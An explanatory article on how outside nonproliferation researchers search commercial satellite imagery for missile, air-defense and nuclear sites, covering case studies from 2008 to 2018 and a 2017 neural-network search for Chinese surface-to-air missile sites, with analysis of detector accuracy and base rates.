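# Neural networks and satellite imagery in nongovernmental nonproliferation research

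## How outsiders search satellite images for weapons sites

For several decades, researchers outside government have used commercial satellite images to find and monitor missile bases, air-defense sites and nuclear plants. Most of them work in nonproliferation, the field concerned with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. They do open-source research, which uses only information that anyone can obtain or buy, including satellite images, state television footage, maps, budget documents and company announcements. For most of this period they searched the images by eye, but since about 2017 some groups have used neural networks for the first search. These programs learn to recognize a visual pattern from labelled examples.

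The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, did much of this work. WorldECR (2018), a trade journal on export controls, listed 3D modelling, geospatial analysis and social media among the tools in the center's courses. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, publishes estimates of the world's nuclear forces. Its analysts use official documents, testimony and freedom-of-information releases as well as images, according to *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025), which the federation published for beginners. Engineers at the University of Missouri's Center for Geospatial Intelligence were interested in applying machine learning to satellite images, and Chinese air-defense sites were a hard test case because they are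 so rare.

These institutions are small, and not all of them are secure. Middlebury decided in 2025 to wind down the Monterey institute's in-person programs, citing several years of deficits, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Soka University of America moves to acquire Middlebury College's international studies institute*. In August 2026 Soka University of America (2026) announced that it had established a campus there and would continue some of the degrees, including the master's in nonproliferation. Toki's (2026) *CNS Summer Undergraduate Fellows Share Research with Longtime Supporters* suggests that the James Martin Center was still working under its own name that month. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the center's best-known image analysts, has since joined Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, as CISAC (2026) announced in September.

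Governments use their own satellites and sensors, called "national technical means" in arms control, to check whether other states keep agreements, and they ordinarily keep the images secret. According to Jane's Intelligence Review (2019), the United States once ran its image analysis entirely through classified channels, from collection to distribution. Outsiders see less and depend on others for images. A company must have photographed the site and be willing to release the images at a price they can afford. The Federation of American Scientists warns on its web page for Krawec's guide that Google has agreed more than once to censor imagery at governments' request. However, outsiders are free to publish the images alongside their claims, so that readers can check the claims.

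Researchers without security clearances can still make accurate estimates. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2010 his colleague Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads, just before the government declassified the true figure of 5,113. But they relied on many kinds of documents, so their accuracy doesn't show how well anyone can find an unknown site in a satellite image.

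### What the images show

Analysts describe the sharpness of an image by its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Dividing an object's length by this distance gives the approximate number of pixels it spans. The table does this for a launch vehicle 12 m long and an air-defense site 250 m across.

| Ground per pixel | Pixels along the vehicle | Pixels across the site | What an analyst can usually make out |
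|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 24 | 500 | Launch vehicles, missiles on their pads, parts of a reactor complex |
| 1 m | 12 | 250 | The layout of a site; an aircraft, but not its type |
| 3 m | 4 | 83 | New buildings, roads and cleared ground |
| 30 m | less than 1 | 8 | Large construction, and usually only with software |

The entry on aircraft comes from Korda, who writes that sixteen years ago the best resolution most outsiders could get was about 1 m. Several companies now offer 25 cm or better, which is sharp enough to show people. European Space Imaging's *From Sensor to Soldier* rates 1 m as too coarse for examining vehicles clearly, though the company sells sharper imagery.

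Researchers choose an image resolution based on the object they are looking for. A surface-to-air missile (SAM) site, from which a crew fires missiles at aircraft, typically has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post or radar. Marcum, Davis and colleagues searched for that whole pattern in images with 1 m resolution (*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, 2017). Cannaday, Davis and colleagues used 0.5 m images to pick out single missiles and the vehicles that carry, raise and fire them (*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, 2020).

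Even in a high-resolution image, weather, viewing angle and shadows affect what an analyst can see. Clouds can hide a site, and snow changes how it looks. A building's walls are visible from an angle but not from straight overhead. Shadows can help reveal a building's shape, as when Krawec recognized the domed roof of a Chinese reactor building from its curved shadow.

Sharper images also cover less ground. Those that resolve half a meter are taken mostly of places that already interest someone, and a secret site is likely to be elsewhere. Analysts at the James Martin Center raised this problem in 2021 in *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, a Trajectory Magazine article that also recommends ENVI, the image software they used. For wider coverage, they used images from the company Planet, whose large fleet of satellites photographed the Earth almost daily at about 3 m, and free 30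 m images from the American Landsat satellites. Korda writes that some companies can now image the entire globe at 50 cm every day. He cites no operator's figures, and being able to photograph everywhere daily doesn't mean a company has yesterday's picture of a given valley.

The usual compromise is "tipping and cueing", in which an analyst watches a wide area in cheap, frequent, blurry images. When something changes (the tip), the analyst buys or orders a sharp image of that spot (the cue).

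The Monterey analysts describe their own mistake of checking a site too rarely. In 2013 an analyst writing for Jane's identified a missile base near Dawadmi in Saudi Arabia. The Monterey center gave it low priority and looked again only every few years, when Google Earth had a new free image. In 2018 its analysts noticed new construction, had Planet take a sharp picture, and concluded that the site was a Chinese-supplied ballistic missile plant. American officials confirmed in late 2019 that US intelligence had reached the same conclusion.

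The analysts went back to the Landsat images and found that the construction was already visible in November 2014. An off-the-shelf program for detecting change had missed it and marked only the shadows. Sorting the pixels into 30 classes by spectral signature (roughly, color) worked better. One class covered most of the buildings and disturbed earth, and it had grown substantially since April 2013. By the center's account, the right software would have revealed the construction nearly four years earlier. That is plausible, but the analysts already knew where to look and what had been built there. They don't report how many other places on a watch list would have triggered the same alarm because of a new farm or quarry.

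Unlike cameras, radar satellites work at night and through cloud, because they send out their own pulses and record the echoes. The technique, called synthetic aperture radar, combines the echoes from a stretch of the satellite's path into one image, as if a single very long antenna had taken it. If the satellite repeats its path, software can compare the two passes and mark where the ground has changed, which analysts call coherent change detection. Korda gives the example of a road leading into a facility. An ordinary image shows only the road. The radar comparison shows that something disturbed the surface between the two dates, but not whether it was, for example, construction or heavy vehicles.

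### From labelled examples to a list of candidates

Even then, someone still has to search a lot of ground. Broad area search means looking for one kind of site across a large region without knowing where the sites are. A neural-network detector is meant to shorten this search. It takes an image chip, a small square cut from a satellite image, and returns a score for how likely the chip is to contain the object. Marcum and colleagues describe at length how one is built and used, and the 2020 study followed the same outline.

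Training starts with real examples, called positives. The Missouri team began with a public compilation of SAM sites, checked the locations against satellite images, and for their Chinese detector kept 94 sites that lay in China but outside the region they meant to search. For negatives, they cut four image chips per site, 5 km to its north, south, east and west. At that distance, the chips exclude the site but show similar fields and soil. Otherwise, the network might do well in training just by learning to recognize the kind of terrain where air-defense units are usually placed.

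Ninety-four examples are very few for a network with 48 million adjustable weights, so the team made 9,504 variants of each chip by mirroring it, rotating it in steps of 5 degrees, shifting it and making black-and-white copies. They also started with a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs, which had given it usable filters for shapes and textures. They then ran the chips through the network repeatedly, adjusting the weights to raise the scores for the positives and lower them for the negatives.

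The trained detector then moves across the region as a sliding window, examining one chip at a time. In the Missouri search, each chip was 256 m wide and offset 64 m from the last, an overlap of 75%. Without overlap, a site on the border between two chips would be split, and the detector might not recognize either half. But overlap also increases the number of chips to process. Every point on the ground falls inside about sixteen chips, and halving the step would quadruple the total. This is partly why the method suits large objects. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) acknowledges that sliding windows work for missile sites, which are all about the same size and hundreds of meters across, but not for small objects scattered over a large image.

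The team then kept only chips that scored at least 99%, because they thought a cutoff of 50% would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Since the chips overlap, a real site usually produces high scores in several neighboring chips. A clustering program merges these hits into one candidate site, a location that no person has yet reviewed. The program weights each hit by the other hits within 150 m, counting nearer ones more, then pulls the hits toward the densest point and ranks the resulting clusters by their total weight. It discards any hit with no neighbors as noise. This rule is sensible on the whole, but it made the team miss one real site where only a single chip had scored high enough.

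A person then reviews the ranked list in order. The Missouri reviewers saw each candidate on a web page, in a wide view for context and a close view for detail, and pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it.

### Scoring a search

To score a search, researchers need a reference list, the set of sites that they take as real. Recall is the share of those sites that the search finds. Precision is the share of flagged locations that are real sites. Either one is easy to get by itself: a program that flags every chip has perfect recall, and one that flags only the single most obvious site in the country will probably have perfect precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

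F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These numbers depend heavily on the base rate, which is how common the object is among everything searched. This table shows the results of running a hypothetical detector on a test set and then on a region. The detector recognizes 90% of the chips with a site and wrongly flags 1% of the chips without one. All the figures are invented.

| | Test set | Region |
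|---|---|---|
| Chips with a site | 100 | 10 |
| Chips without a site | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chips correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 1.8% |
| Share of all chips judged correctly | 94.5% | 99.0% |

Both columns show results for the same detector. Precision is much lower in the region only because the base rate falls from one chip in two to about one in ten thousand. Plain accuracy, in the last row, is higher in the region even though 1,000 of the detector's 1,009 flags there were false, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99% on the same measure.

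Cannaday and colleagues make the same point at a realistic scale in their introduction. They assume a detector with 99% average accuracy that searches 10,000 square km of imagery at 0.5 m per pixel, divided into chips of 128 by 128 pixels that overlap by 50%. The calculation is as follows.

- A chip is 128 × 0.5 m = 64 m wide.
- With 50% overlap, each chip starts 32 m from the last, so each one accounts for 32 × 32 = 1,024 square m of ground.
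- The area is 10,000,000,000 square m, which makes about 9,766,000 chips.
- One percent of those is about 98,000 errors.

The paper gives 88,000, which differs from this figure by about a tenth but supports the same argument. It shows no calculation that would explain the difference, though 88,000 would fit an area of roughly 9,000 square km at the same settings.

The novice reviewers in the Missouri search took about 1.2 seconds per candidate. At that pace, they would need about 33 hours to clear the 98,000 false alarms from this one area, before any clustering. The team's student searchers, working without a detector, took about six hours per 10,000 square km. A 99% detector could therefore make the job several times slower if its output were not clustered. Cannaday and colleagues warn that reviewers facing so many errors will also tire and stop trusting the detector.

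Marcum and colleagues define "average accuracy" as the mean of two rates, the share of positives that the detector gets right and the share of negatives. In a search for something rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the second rate. A detector that gets 98% of positives and 100% of negatives right has the same 99% average as one that gets 100% of positives and 98% of negatives right, but over those 10,000 square km the first would raise no false alarms and the second about 195,000.

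The 2020 Missouri detector had an F1 score above 99% in testing. In a search of a real stretch of China, it found all 16 known sites but flagged 354 candidates in total, so its precision was 4.5% and its F1 score was below 9%.

Tests can also overstate a detector's error rate. For the 2017 detector, Marcum and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.6% in testing at the 99% threshold. At that rate, their search of 19.7 million chips would have produced about 315,000 hits, but it produced 9,278. The test was probably too small to give a reliable rate. It used 94 sites with four negatives for each, or 376 negatives in all, so 1.6% is about six chips. The figure is also odd because they report only 0.3% at the looser 50% threshold, and raising a threshold should never add hits. A search over millions of chips depends on error rates of one in a thousand or less, which a few hundred test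 chips can't measure.

### Candidates and facts

All of these scores are calculated as if the reference list were correct, but the list is itself a collection of judgments, as Marcum and colleagues acknowledge. Crews move modern launchers between sites, take them on exercises or park them in sheds, so an empty pad in one image does not show that a site is out of use. The team therefore accepted a location, active or not, if it had several launch areas and related features in a recognizable pattern. A correct hit in their tables is a place that an experienced analyst would identify as a SAM site from its layout. A single image often can't show whether any missiles were there.

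The rest of the field faces the same gap between finding a candidate site and establishing what it is. At Dawadmi, the Landsat pixels showed only that somebody was building something. Identifying it as a missile plant took a sharp image and people who knew what such a plant looks like. China's silo fields, which outside researchers found in 2021, posed a similar problem, because a picture of a silo under construction does not show what will go into it.

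The CFR-600, the reactor Krawec studied, shows how an image can mislead someone who lacks the background. It is a Chinese fast breeder, a type that produces more plutonium than it consumes, so outsiders want to know whether it is running. Many power plants emit a visible plume of vapor when they run. But liquid sodium cools this reactor, and the heat and inert gases that leave its stack do not typically condense visibly, so the lack of a plume is not evidence that the reactor is idle. Krawec therefore reads about the reactor's design, construction dates, fuel deliveries, and announcements by the companies involved before she examines images. She also compared a ground photograph taken during construction with the satellite view to confirm the outline of the second reactor building.

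## Searching by eye and by crowd, 2008–2018

Before any of these groups tried neural networks, people did the whole search by eye. They scrolled through images on Google Earth, usually in an area they had heard about from rumors, defectors or state television, and compared what they saw with buildings and vehicles they already knew.

### Launch pads near Delingha

Rumors had long placed nuclear missiles in northern Qinghai, a province in central China. Kristensen's *Extensive Nuclear Missile Deployment Area Discovered in Central China* reported 58 launch pads there, 36 west of the city of Delingha and 22 northwest of Da Qaidam. The pads lay along about 275 km of highway, nearly all on its north side.

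Many of the pads were easy to overlook. The two largest were circles 70 m across, which Kristensen thought were meant for older liquid-fuel missiles because those need many fuel trucks around them until shortly before launch. The most common type was a rectangle only 15 m long, large enough for the DF-21, a medium-range solid-fuel missile that needs fewer support vehicles. Two pads held what he took to be DF-21 launchers. Shorter-range missiles could also have used the pads, but he thought this unlikely, relying on repeated Pentagon reports that all of China's short-range units were near Taiwan.

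He found the missile brigade's base by matching objects across dates. Images from 2005 and 2006 showed long tents, huts and a gate on remote pads. An image from 28 February 2008 showed very similar tents and gates in a compound in downtown Delingha, and he concluded that this was the brigade's headquarters. Camouflage nets in the compound covered other shapes 27 to 56 m long. Even the shortest was twice the length of a DF-21 launcher, and he couldn't tell whether they were vehicles or stacked equipment.

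Kristensen thought there were probably more pads, because Google Earth did not yet have images of parts of the route. He reports no independent check before publication, but he released a Google Earth file with the article so that readers could examine the sites themselves.

### The North Korean launcher buildings

In April 2012 North Korea paraded six large missiles on trucks that Chinese bloggers recognized as a Chinese model. Officials in Beijing said that a Chinese firm had sold only the chassis, supposedly for logging, and that North Korea had added the machinery that raises the missile. In *That Ain't My Truck* (2014), Lewis, Hanham and Lee tested this claim by looking for the place where North Korea would have done the work.

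The team began with a few seconds of propaganda film shot inside a tall assembly hall. The hall had high windows along only one of its long sides, irregularly spaced windows at one end, and a raised section of roof. They rebuilt the interior in SketchUp, a free 3D modelling program, to work out what the building would look like from outside.

Defectors had given different names and locations for the launcher factories, but several of their accounts pointed to the same 10 km stretch of river valley in Chagang Province. Volunteers' maps showed SAM sites around one part of the valley, which suggested that the government had something to defend there. The team searched that part first and found a matching hall less than a kilometer from a SAM site.

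Older images showed that North Korea had altered the hall's roof between 2004 and 2011. Colleagues had already built a scale model of the launcher from parade photographs and the truck maker's specifications. In the model, the new KN-08 missile could stand upright under the new roof but not under the old one. The team also bought a low-angle satellite image, in which the windows along the south side had the same uneven spacing as those in the film. The images they bought cost several hundred dollars in all, according to the KSJD public radio report *How Most Anyone Can Find Photos Of Secret Government Sites*.

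One clip showed an older type of launcher in front of a continuous row of windows, which the hall didn't have. Lewis and colleagues suggested that North Korea had changed the windows along with the roof, or that the film crew had used a nearly identical hall a few kilometers away, but they didn't settle on either explanation. They were also puzzled about how workers could maneuver such a long truck in a hall barely wide enough for it. Lewis recalls in *L'emploi des sources ouvertes pour l'étude de la prolifération nucléaire* that a colleague asked on Facebook, and her cousin replied that factories move large vehicles on casters.

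The evidence for the location is strong because the windows, roof and dimensions all match. The conclusion about China is less secure, because a hall tall enough to raise a missile would also be useful for testing or repairing launchers that had arrived complete. The article first says that China "probably" exported only the bare chassis, but its conclusion omits "probably". 38 North's *North Korea's No. 65 Factory Is Not a Missile Base* (2017) also describes North Korea converting the trucks in two halls with raised roofs. But 38 North also published the original article, so this may not be independent confirmation.

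Relying on propaganda is risky because governments stage and edit it. In January 2016 North Korea broadcast what it called a successful missile launch from a submarine. Analysts at the James Martin Center found that the footage showed a single launch edited to look like several shots, according to Middlebury Magazine's *True Detectives* (2018). One clip ran a few frames longer than the others, and the extra frames showed the missile exploding.

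David Albright, whose Institute for Science and International Security also studies satellite images, told KSJD that secret nuclear sites were still very hard to find because groups like his didn't know where to look. In the North Korean case, defectors had narrowed the search to one valley before the team looked at any images of it.

### The disputed site in Tehran

In February 2015, as negotiators were nearing a deal to limit Iran's nuclear program, an exiled opposition group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran said that Iran had a secret uranium enrichment plant in suburban Tehran. Such plants use fast-spinning centrifuges to produce uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. The group said the plant lay beneath the premises of Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards. The group described four narrow underground halls, built between 2004 and 2008, and a lead-lined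 door to block radiation.

In *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation*, a guide for the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lewis explains how he and his colleagues tested the claim. They first looked for signs of construction. On flat ground, crews normally dig a large pit, build inside it and cover the building with earth, as they did at Natanz, Iran's known underground enrichment plant. Google Earth had 30 images of the Matiran site, seven of them from the years in question, and none showed a pit or any other unusual construction. This was the best evidence from the images, because digging is hard to hide even when the finished plant is well hidden.

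They also looked for what a working plant would need. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, found no electrical substation, no high-voltage lines and no tunnel entrance for trucks. In winter images he saw no bare patches where warm air from vents would have melted the snow. He also saw no vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images over ten years. This last argument is weak because so few images can easily miss traffic, and a visitor later turned out to have taken a car into the site.

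Tamara Patton, a Middlebury graduate, had built 3D models of known centrifuge plants from photographs. Such plants need a lot of room for other equipment, such as the autoclaves that heat the uranium compound into a gas. In *Computer Aided Modeling*, Lewis judged that the four narrow halls did not have enough space for it. That counts against the group's description, though an informant could have described a real plant inaccurately.

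The group had released a photograph of the door, but outside analysts found an uncropped version on the website of an Iranian safe manufacturer. The full picture showed windows, so the door was above ground. The files contained no location data, but Lewis explains in *Metadata* that their encoding and software matched those of the company's other promotional pictures. He identified the warehouse by comparing those pictures with satellite images. A lead-lined door would also have made little sense, because uranium mostly emits alpha particles, and Baxter points out that a couple of sheets of paper can stop them.

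Finally, they found a European contractor who had been there. He had uploaded GPS tracks of his trips to OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers. The time stamps showed that he had driven past the supposed roadblocks without stopping. Lewis and Paul-Anton Krüger, a German journalist, contacted him and confirmed his identity. He told them that the site made identity documents and had many foreign visitors. Lewis dates the trips to 2014 in the guide but to February 2013 elsewhere. The contractor has since removed the track, so readers can't easily check which date is right.

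Lewis concluded that the site "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility," and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Lewis concedes in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* that the images alone did not disprove the allegation, and a contractor visiting a document factory wouldn't necessarily have seen a hidden basement. But the group's main exhibit was false, and nothing else supported its story.

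The American government also said it did not believe the claim, and the story soon died. Lewis gives open-source research part of the credit and contrasts the case with one from 1998, when someone leaked a classified suspicion that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. The Clinton administration spent months negotiating for an inspection, which found that the site was suitable for neither a reactor nor a plant to extract plutonium. The comparison is some evidence that the outside research mattered in 2015, but it can't show how much, since American officials also had their own sources.

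Outsiders sometimes find evidence that supports an accusation. In a case Lewis describes, villagers in Myanmar said the government had razed their homes to build an arms factory. The government denied the claim and arrested the journalists who reported it. Analysts then found the factory in satellite images.

### The Georgetown tunnel study

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and his students completed a 363-page study of China's military tunnels. Their sources included Google Earth, blogs and military journals, according to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*. Karber said China might have 3,000 miles (about 4,800 km) of tunnels, which could hide up to 3,000 nuclear warheads. Vice put earlier estimates at 80 to 400 warheads. Before its release, the study had prompted a congressional hearing and circulated among senior Pentagon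 officials.

Critics mainly attacked the warhead figure. In *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, Kulacki (2011) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, noted that most of the study's material was about tunnels and limited his criticism to the warheads. The study had taken its high figure from Chinese blog posts. Lewis wrote on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2011), that the posts came from a message on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and that the message came from an article in a Hong Kong dissident publication. According to Space War's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force*, Kulacki had found the original article and identified the magazine as *The Trend*. The blog posts therefore repeated one unreliable claim and could not confirm each other.

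Karber maintained that the source was an official Chinese document. He also told Voice of America that the most conservative assumption still gave close to 2,000 warheads, because China had been building them for 45 years. That would be about 44 a year. This estimate didn't rely on the magazine article, but China would have needed enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for all those weapons, and Lewis asked in the same report where the plutonium had come from. In *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, Zhang used newer data on China's stocks of bomb material to argue that it had only a few hundred weapons.

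Karber also asked why China would need so many tunnels for only about 300 warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) replied that a country afraid of attack might well build them to protect a small force. More tunnels give an attacker more places to search, whether or not they contain more missiles. The length of the tunnels is therefore poor evidence of how many warheads China has.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011), Kristensen examined one of the tunnel sites. He laid an outline of a DF-31 missile launcher over the satellite image and found that the vehicle would have trouble turning on the roads. The site looked more like a munitions depot. He called the collection of material impressive but said the study did public debate a disservice, and he listed headlines that had already repeated the 3,000 figure.

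### Geo4Nonpro and its crowd

Most of this work depended on a few experienced people. In 2016 the James Martin Center started Geo4Nonpro, a website where a larger group could study satellite images of known or suspected weapons sites. In *Geo4Nonpro 2.0*, Hanham, Lewis and colleagues (2018) describe the site's first two years and the new version they launched in June 2018.

The center called its users a "curated" crowd. It invited 526 people with expertise in weapons, satellite images or particular regions, and 237 (45%) joined. Others could ask for an account by email, and a staff member did a basic check before approving it. The check did not limit accounts to professionals, and the most active user on one of the Syrian sites, who added nearly 30 notes, claimed to be in the third year of high school.

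Each site had its own page, which the center called a campaign. Users could display two images at once and fade between them to look for changes. To annotate a feature, they dropped a pin on the map and typed a note, and they could also add a link. They could view everyone's pins or only their own.

Four of the first version's seven campaigns continued in the second version, which added three more. The three that did not continue covered arms factories in Myanmar, a North Korean submarine shipyard and Russia's nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya. The table shows what users contributed to the seven campaigns in the 2018 version.

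| Site | Subject | What users marked |
|---|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, North Korea | Nuclear tests | Shelters; nobody outside the center annotated the radar image |
| Shahrud, Iran | Missile tests | A new burn scar at a possible engine test stand |
| Korla, China | Missile tests | Launch pad, plowed snow, new construction, possible radar trucks |
| Kaliningrad, Russia | Munitions storage | A security entrance and two other secured facilities |
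| Barzah and Homs, Syria | Suspected chemical weapons | Nearly 30 features around Barzah; one missile strike at Homs |
| Hamhung, North Korea | Solid-fuel missile engines | A handful of features |
| Kangson, North Korea | Suspected uranium enrichment | Entrance, monuments, main building, housing |

The crowd did best with clear images of distinctive objects. At Shahrud, a new user spotted the burn scar soon after the center uploaded the image. Hanham and colleagues thought the small area covered by the image helped direct users to the important part. Narrowing the area also meant the center had already done much of the searching. News coverage brought in more users, but unfamiliar kinds of images, such as radar and near-infrared, seemed to discourage them.

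The crowd did not discover Kangson, although the report calls it the project's "most impressive discovery." A defector had described the plant, and the *Washington Post* had reported on it in May 2018. Researchers at the center then located a site they believed matched, and a journalist at *The Diplomat* said an intelligence source had confirmed it. Geo4Nonpro hosted the images, and its users labelled buildings and other features around the site. Readers could check the location in the images, but had to rely on an anonymous source for the claim that the plant enriched uranium.

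Hanham and colleagues describe no voting, measure of agreement or other procedure for handling disagreements. Users could not reply to a pin, though the center hoped to add comment threads later. If two people interpreted the same building differently, both notes could remain on the map. The center's staff assessed the results themselves. In the first-year report, *Geo4nonpro.org*, Hanham, Dill and colleagues (2017) found that the crowd identified objects accurately at all seven sites, but said it was unclear whether users could draw broader conclusions from them as an analyst would.

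That report also proposed exploring whether users' annotations could train a program to detect features automatically. The 2018 report dismisses the idea for the time being, saying the sample was too small. It doesn't say how large a sample would be enough and describes no attempt to train a program.

More members might not have solved the problem. The Missouri team trained its detector on a single type of site, but Geo4Nonpro's users chose what to mark and described it in their own words, so the pins at one site could include a security gate, a monument and an apartment building. A spot without a pin wasn't a reliable negative example either, because users might never have looked at it.

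## The 2017 neural-network search for Chinese air-defense sites

A better set of labels for training a detector already existed. Sean O'Connor, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, had spent years mapping SAM sites around the world. He began publishing his blog, IMINT & Analysis, in May 2007, according to his biography on the military aviation website Air Power Australia. ("IMINT" is short for imagery intelligence.)

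O'Connor searched by eye, which he called time-consuming in IMINT & Analysis' *S-25 SAM System Site Analysis* (2007) because he had to examine every panel of sharp imagery in Google Earth. He published the results in a file that anyone could download and asked readers of IMINT & Analysis for feedback. When he couldn't tell which version of a radar he was seeing, he named only its family. In IMINT & Analysis (2010), he planned to find the old American Cold War sites himself as an exercise, although he knew that Google Earth users already had their locations.

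The University of Missouri engineers took their examples from O'Connor's compilation. They wanted to know whether a neural network trained on some of his sites could help people find others, and how much time it would save. In October 2017 they reported that, with the network's help, four people with no experience of satellite images could each search an area the size of Portugal in about 42 minutes, roughly as accurately as trained students who took about 60 hours.

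### The center's government ties

The Missouri team was nongovernmental, but its center did much of its work for the government. The center's "primary mission" is research in support of American defense and intelligence agencies and related industry, according to the University of Missouri's press release for the study, *Deep Learning Used for Rapid Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2017). The center had managed more than $40 million in grants and contracts from such agencies and from defense companies over 15 years, according to an undated university job advertisement, *Assistant, Associate, or Full Research Professor*.

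One of the agencies was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the US military and intelligence services. It had a five-year, $12 million contract with the university to train agency staff in data science, as Berczek (2018) reported in *Mizzou president visits NGA, deepens resolve for academic partnership*. Grant Scott, one of the study's four authors, managed the university's side of an NGA data science program.

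In the paper, Marcum and colleagues thank the foundation of DigitalGlobe, a satellite company, for access to its images, and they name no government sponsor. The study is nongovernmental in the sense that university staff and students did it with images and lists that outsiders could get. But government analysts were the most likely users of the method, as Curt Davis, the center's director, said in interviews.

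### From one analyst's list to a training set

O'Connor's compilation included early-warning radars, test ranges and garrisons as well as SAM sites, and it labelled sites as active, inactive or historical. The Missouri team checked the locations in two stages. First, an analyst opened each one in a web application, checked whether the image was clear and showed a valid SAM site, and moved the marker to the site's center. A second reviewer, usually someone more experienced, then went through the saved images and rejected a small percentage because the download had failed or the site looked doubtful.

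After both checks, the team had 2,570 valid sites. It then removed 361 of them (14%) because their launch pads did not fit inside a window about 250 m across. The networks accepted images of at most 227 by 227 pixels, so at 1 m per pixel an image would have covered only part of a larger site. Coarser pixels would have covered more ground in less detail, but the team does not report trying them.

That left 2,209 sites, including 357 in Egypt, 230 in Russia, 170 in Syria and 108 in China. Fourteen of the Chinese sites lay in the region that the team planned to search. The team trained the detector for that search on the other 94, because a detector trained on the 14 might have memorized them.

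### Choosing a network

The team compared four existing networks, which differ mainly in depth. Each convolutional layer passes small filters over the output of the layer before it, so the early layers respond to edges and textures and the later ones to larger patterns. Very deep networks are hard to train because the corrections tend to shrink as they pass back to the early layers. The two ResNet designs reduce this problem with shortcuts that bypass two or more layers at a time.

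Marcum and colleagues tested each network by fivefold cross-validation. They split the examples into five groups, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They did this with the worldwide examples and again with only the Chinese ones.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Average accuracy, worldwide sites | Average accuracy, Chinese sites |
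|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 5 | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 21 | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 49 | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 100 | 96.4% | 98.2% |

The team chose a ResNet-101 network trained on Chinese sites. They concluded that it had done better than the version trained on sites worldwide, despite having less than a twentieth as many examples, probably because Chinese sites look more alike. They may be right, but the test doesn't establish this, because they tested the first version on Chinese sites and the second on sites everywhere, which was probably harder. They didn't report how well the worldwide version did on Chinese sites alone.

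The Chinese test was also small. Each of the five groups had about 19 sites, so one missed site lowered that group's detection rate by about 5 percentage points. ResNet-101's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the groups, more than the 1.8-point gap between its Chinese and worldwide results.

For the worldwide test, Marcum and colleagues claim that even a 0.1-point difference between networks is statistically significant, because they trained on about 1.6 million chips. But only one in 144 of those chips was an original, and the rest were rotated or mirrored copies. The team tested the networks only on the originals. With 2,209 real sites, the detection rate alone has a sampling error of about half a point. The table is therefore good evidence that the five-layer network was worse than the others, but only weak evidence about which of the others was best.

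Color mattered little. Switching the test images to black and white lowered the accuracy of the three deeper networks by about half a percentage point or less, which makes sense if the networks relied on the arrangement of pads and roads. The small effect was convenient because about 3% of the images of the search region were black and white.

### The search by eye

The search region runs along China's southeast coast, west of Taiwan, and has about 94,000 square km of land. The team divided it into ten boxes, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. O'Connor's list had 14 sites in the region, spread across seven of the boxes.

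To find out how well people could do unaided, the team chose three undergraduates who had each spent 500 to 900 hours extracting map features from satellite images. Their supervisor considered them well above average, but they knew nothing about SAM sites. The team gave them a one-hour briefing, about 15 pictures of Chinese sites from outside the region and a page of advice, and told them not to discuss the search with anyone. Working separately, they each searched every box in mapping software, marked what they found and recorded their hours.

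They took 77, 62 and 42 hours. Between them they failed to mark a real site seven times, and five of those misses were in the box that includes Guangzhou. That box also took them the longest, an average of 11 hours.

### The search with the detector

The team excluded about 5,120 square km of the region, mostly rural, because the only images of it had pixels of 2 m or more and they had trained the network on 1 m images. None of the known sites were there, but remote countryside is a sensible place to put a secret one, and this search would have missed it.

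The detector scored 19,691,304 image chips from the remaining 88,600 square km. The paper's abstract gives about 9,300 chips above the 99% cutoff, but Cannaday and colleagues gave 93,000 when they compared their own detector with this one in 2020. The smaller number is almost certainly right. The hits listed for each box in the 2017 paper add up to 9,278. The clustering program merged these into 2,079 candidates, a reduction of 77.6%, which matches the team's reported figure. If there had been 93,000 hits, the reduction would have been about 98%. The larger number may have an extra zero. It could also be a count at a looser cutoff, but that probably would not have produced the same 2,100 or so candidates shown in the 2020 table.

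Marcum and colleagues say this cut the search area by a factor of about 660. They count each candidate as a square 256 m wide, so all the candidates together cover 136 square km (the exact ratio is closer to 650). But the reviewers' screen showed a larger area for each candidate, with a close view 512 m wide beside a view of the surroundings 1,280 m wide. Counting the wider view and ignoring any overlap, the reviewers were shown about 3,400 square km, a reduction by a factor of about 26. They probably spent little time on the surroundings, so the true reduction in the attention required lies between these figures.

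Only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real sites, or about one in 139. The detector had given all 16 real sites a high enough score, but the clustering program discarded one as an isolated hit, even though the network had scored that chip at 99.999%.

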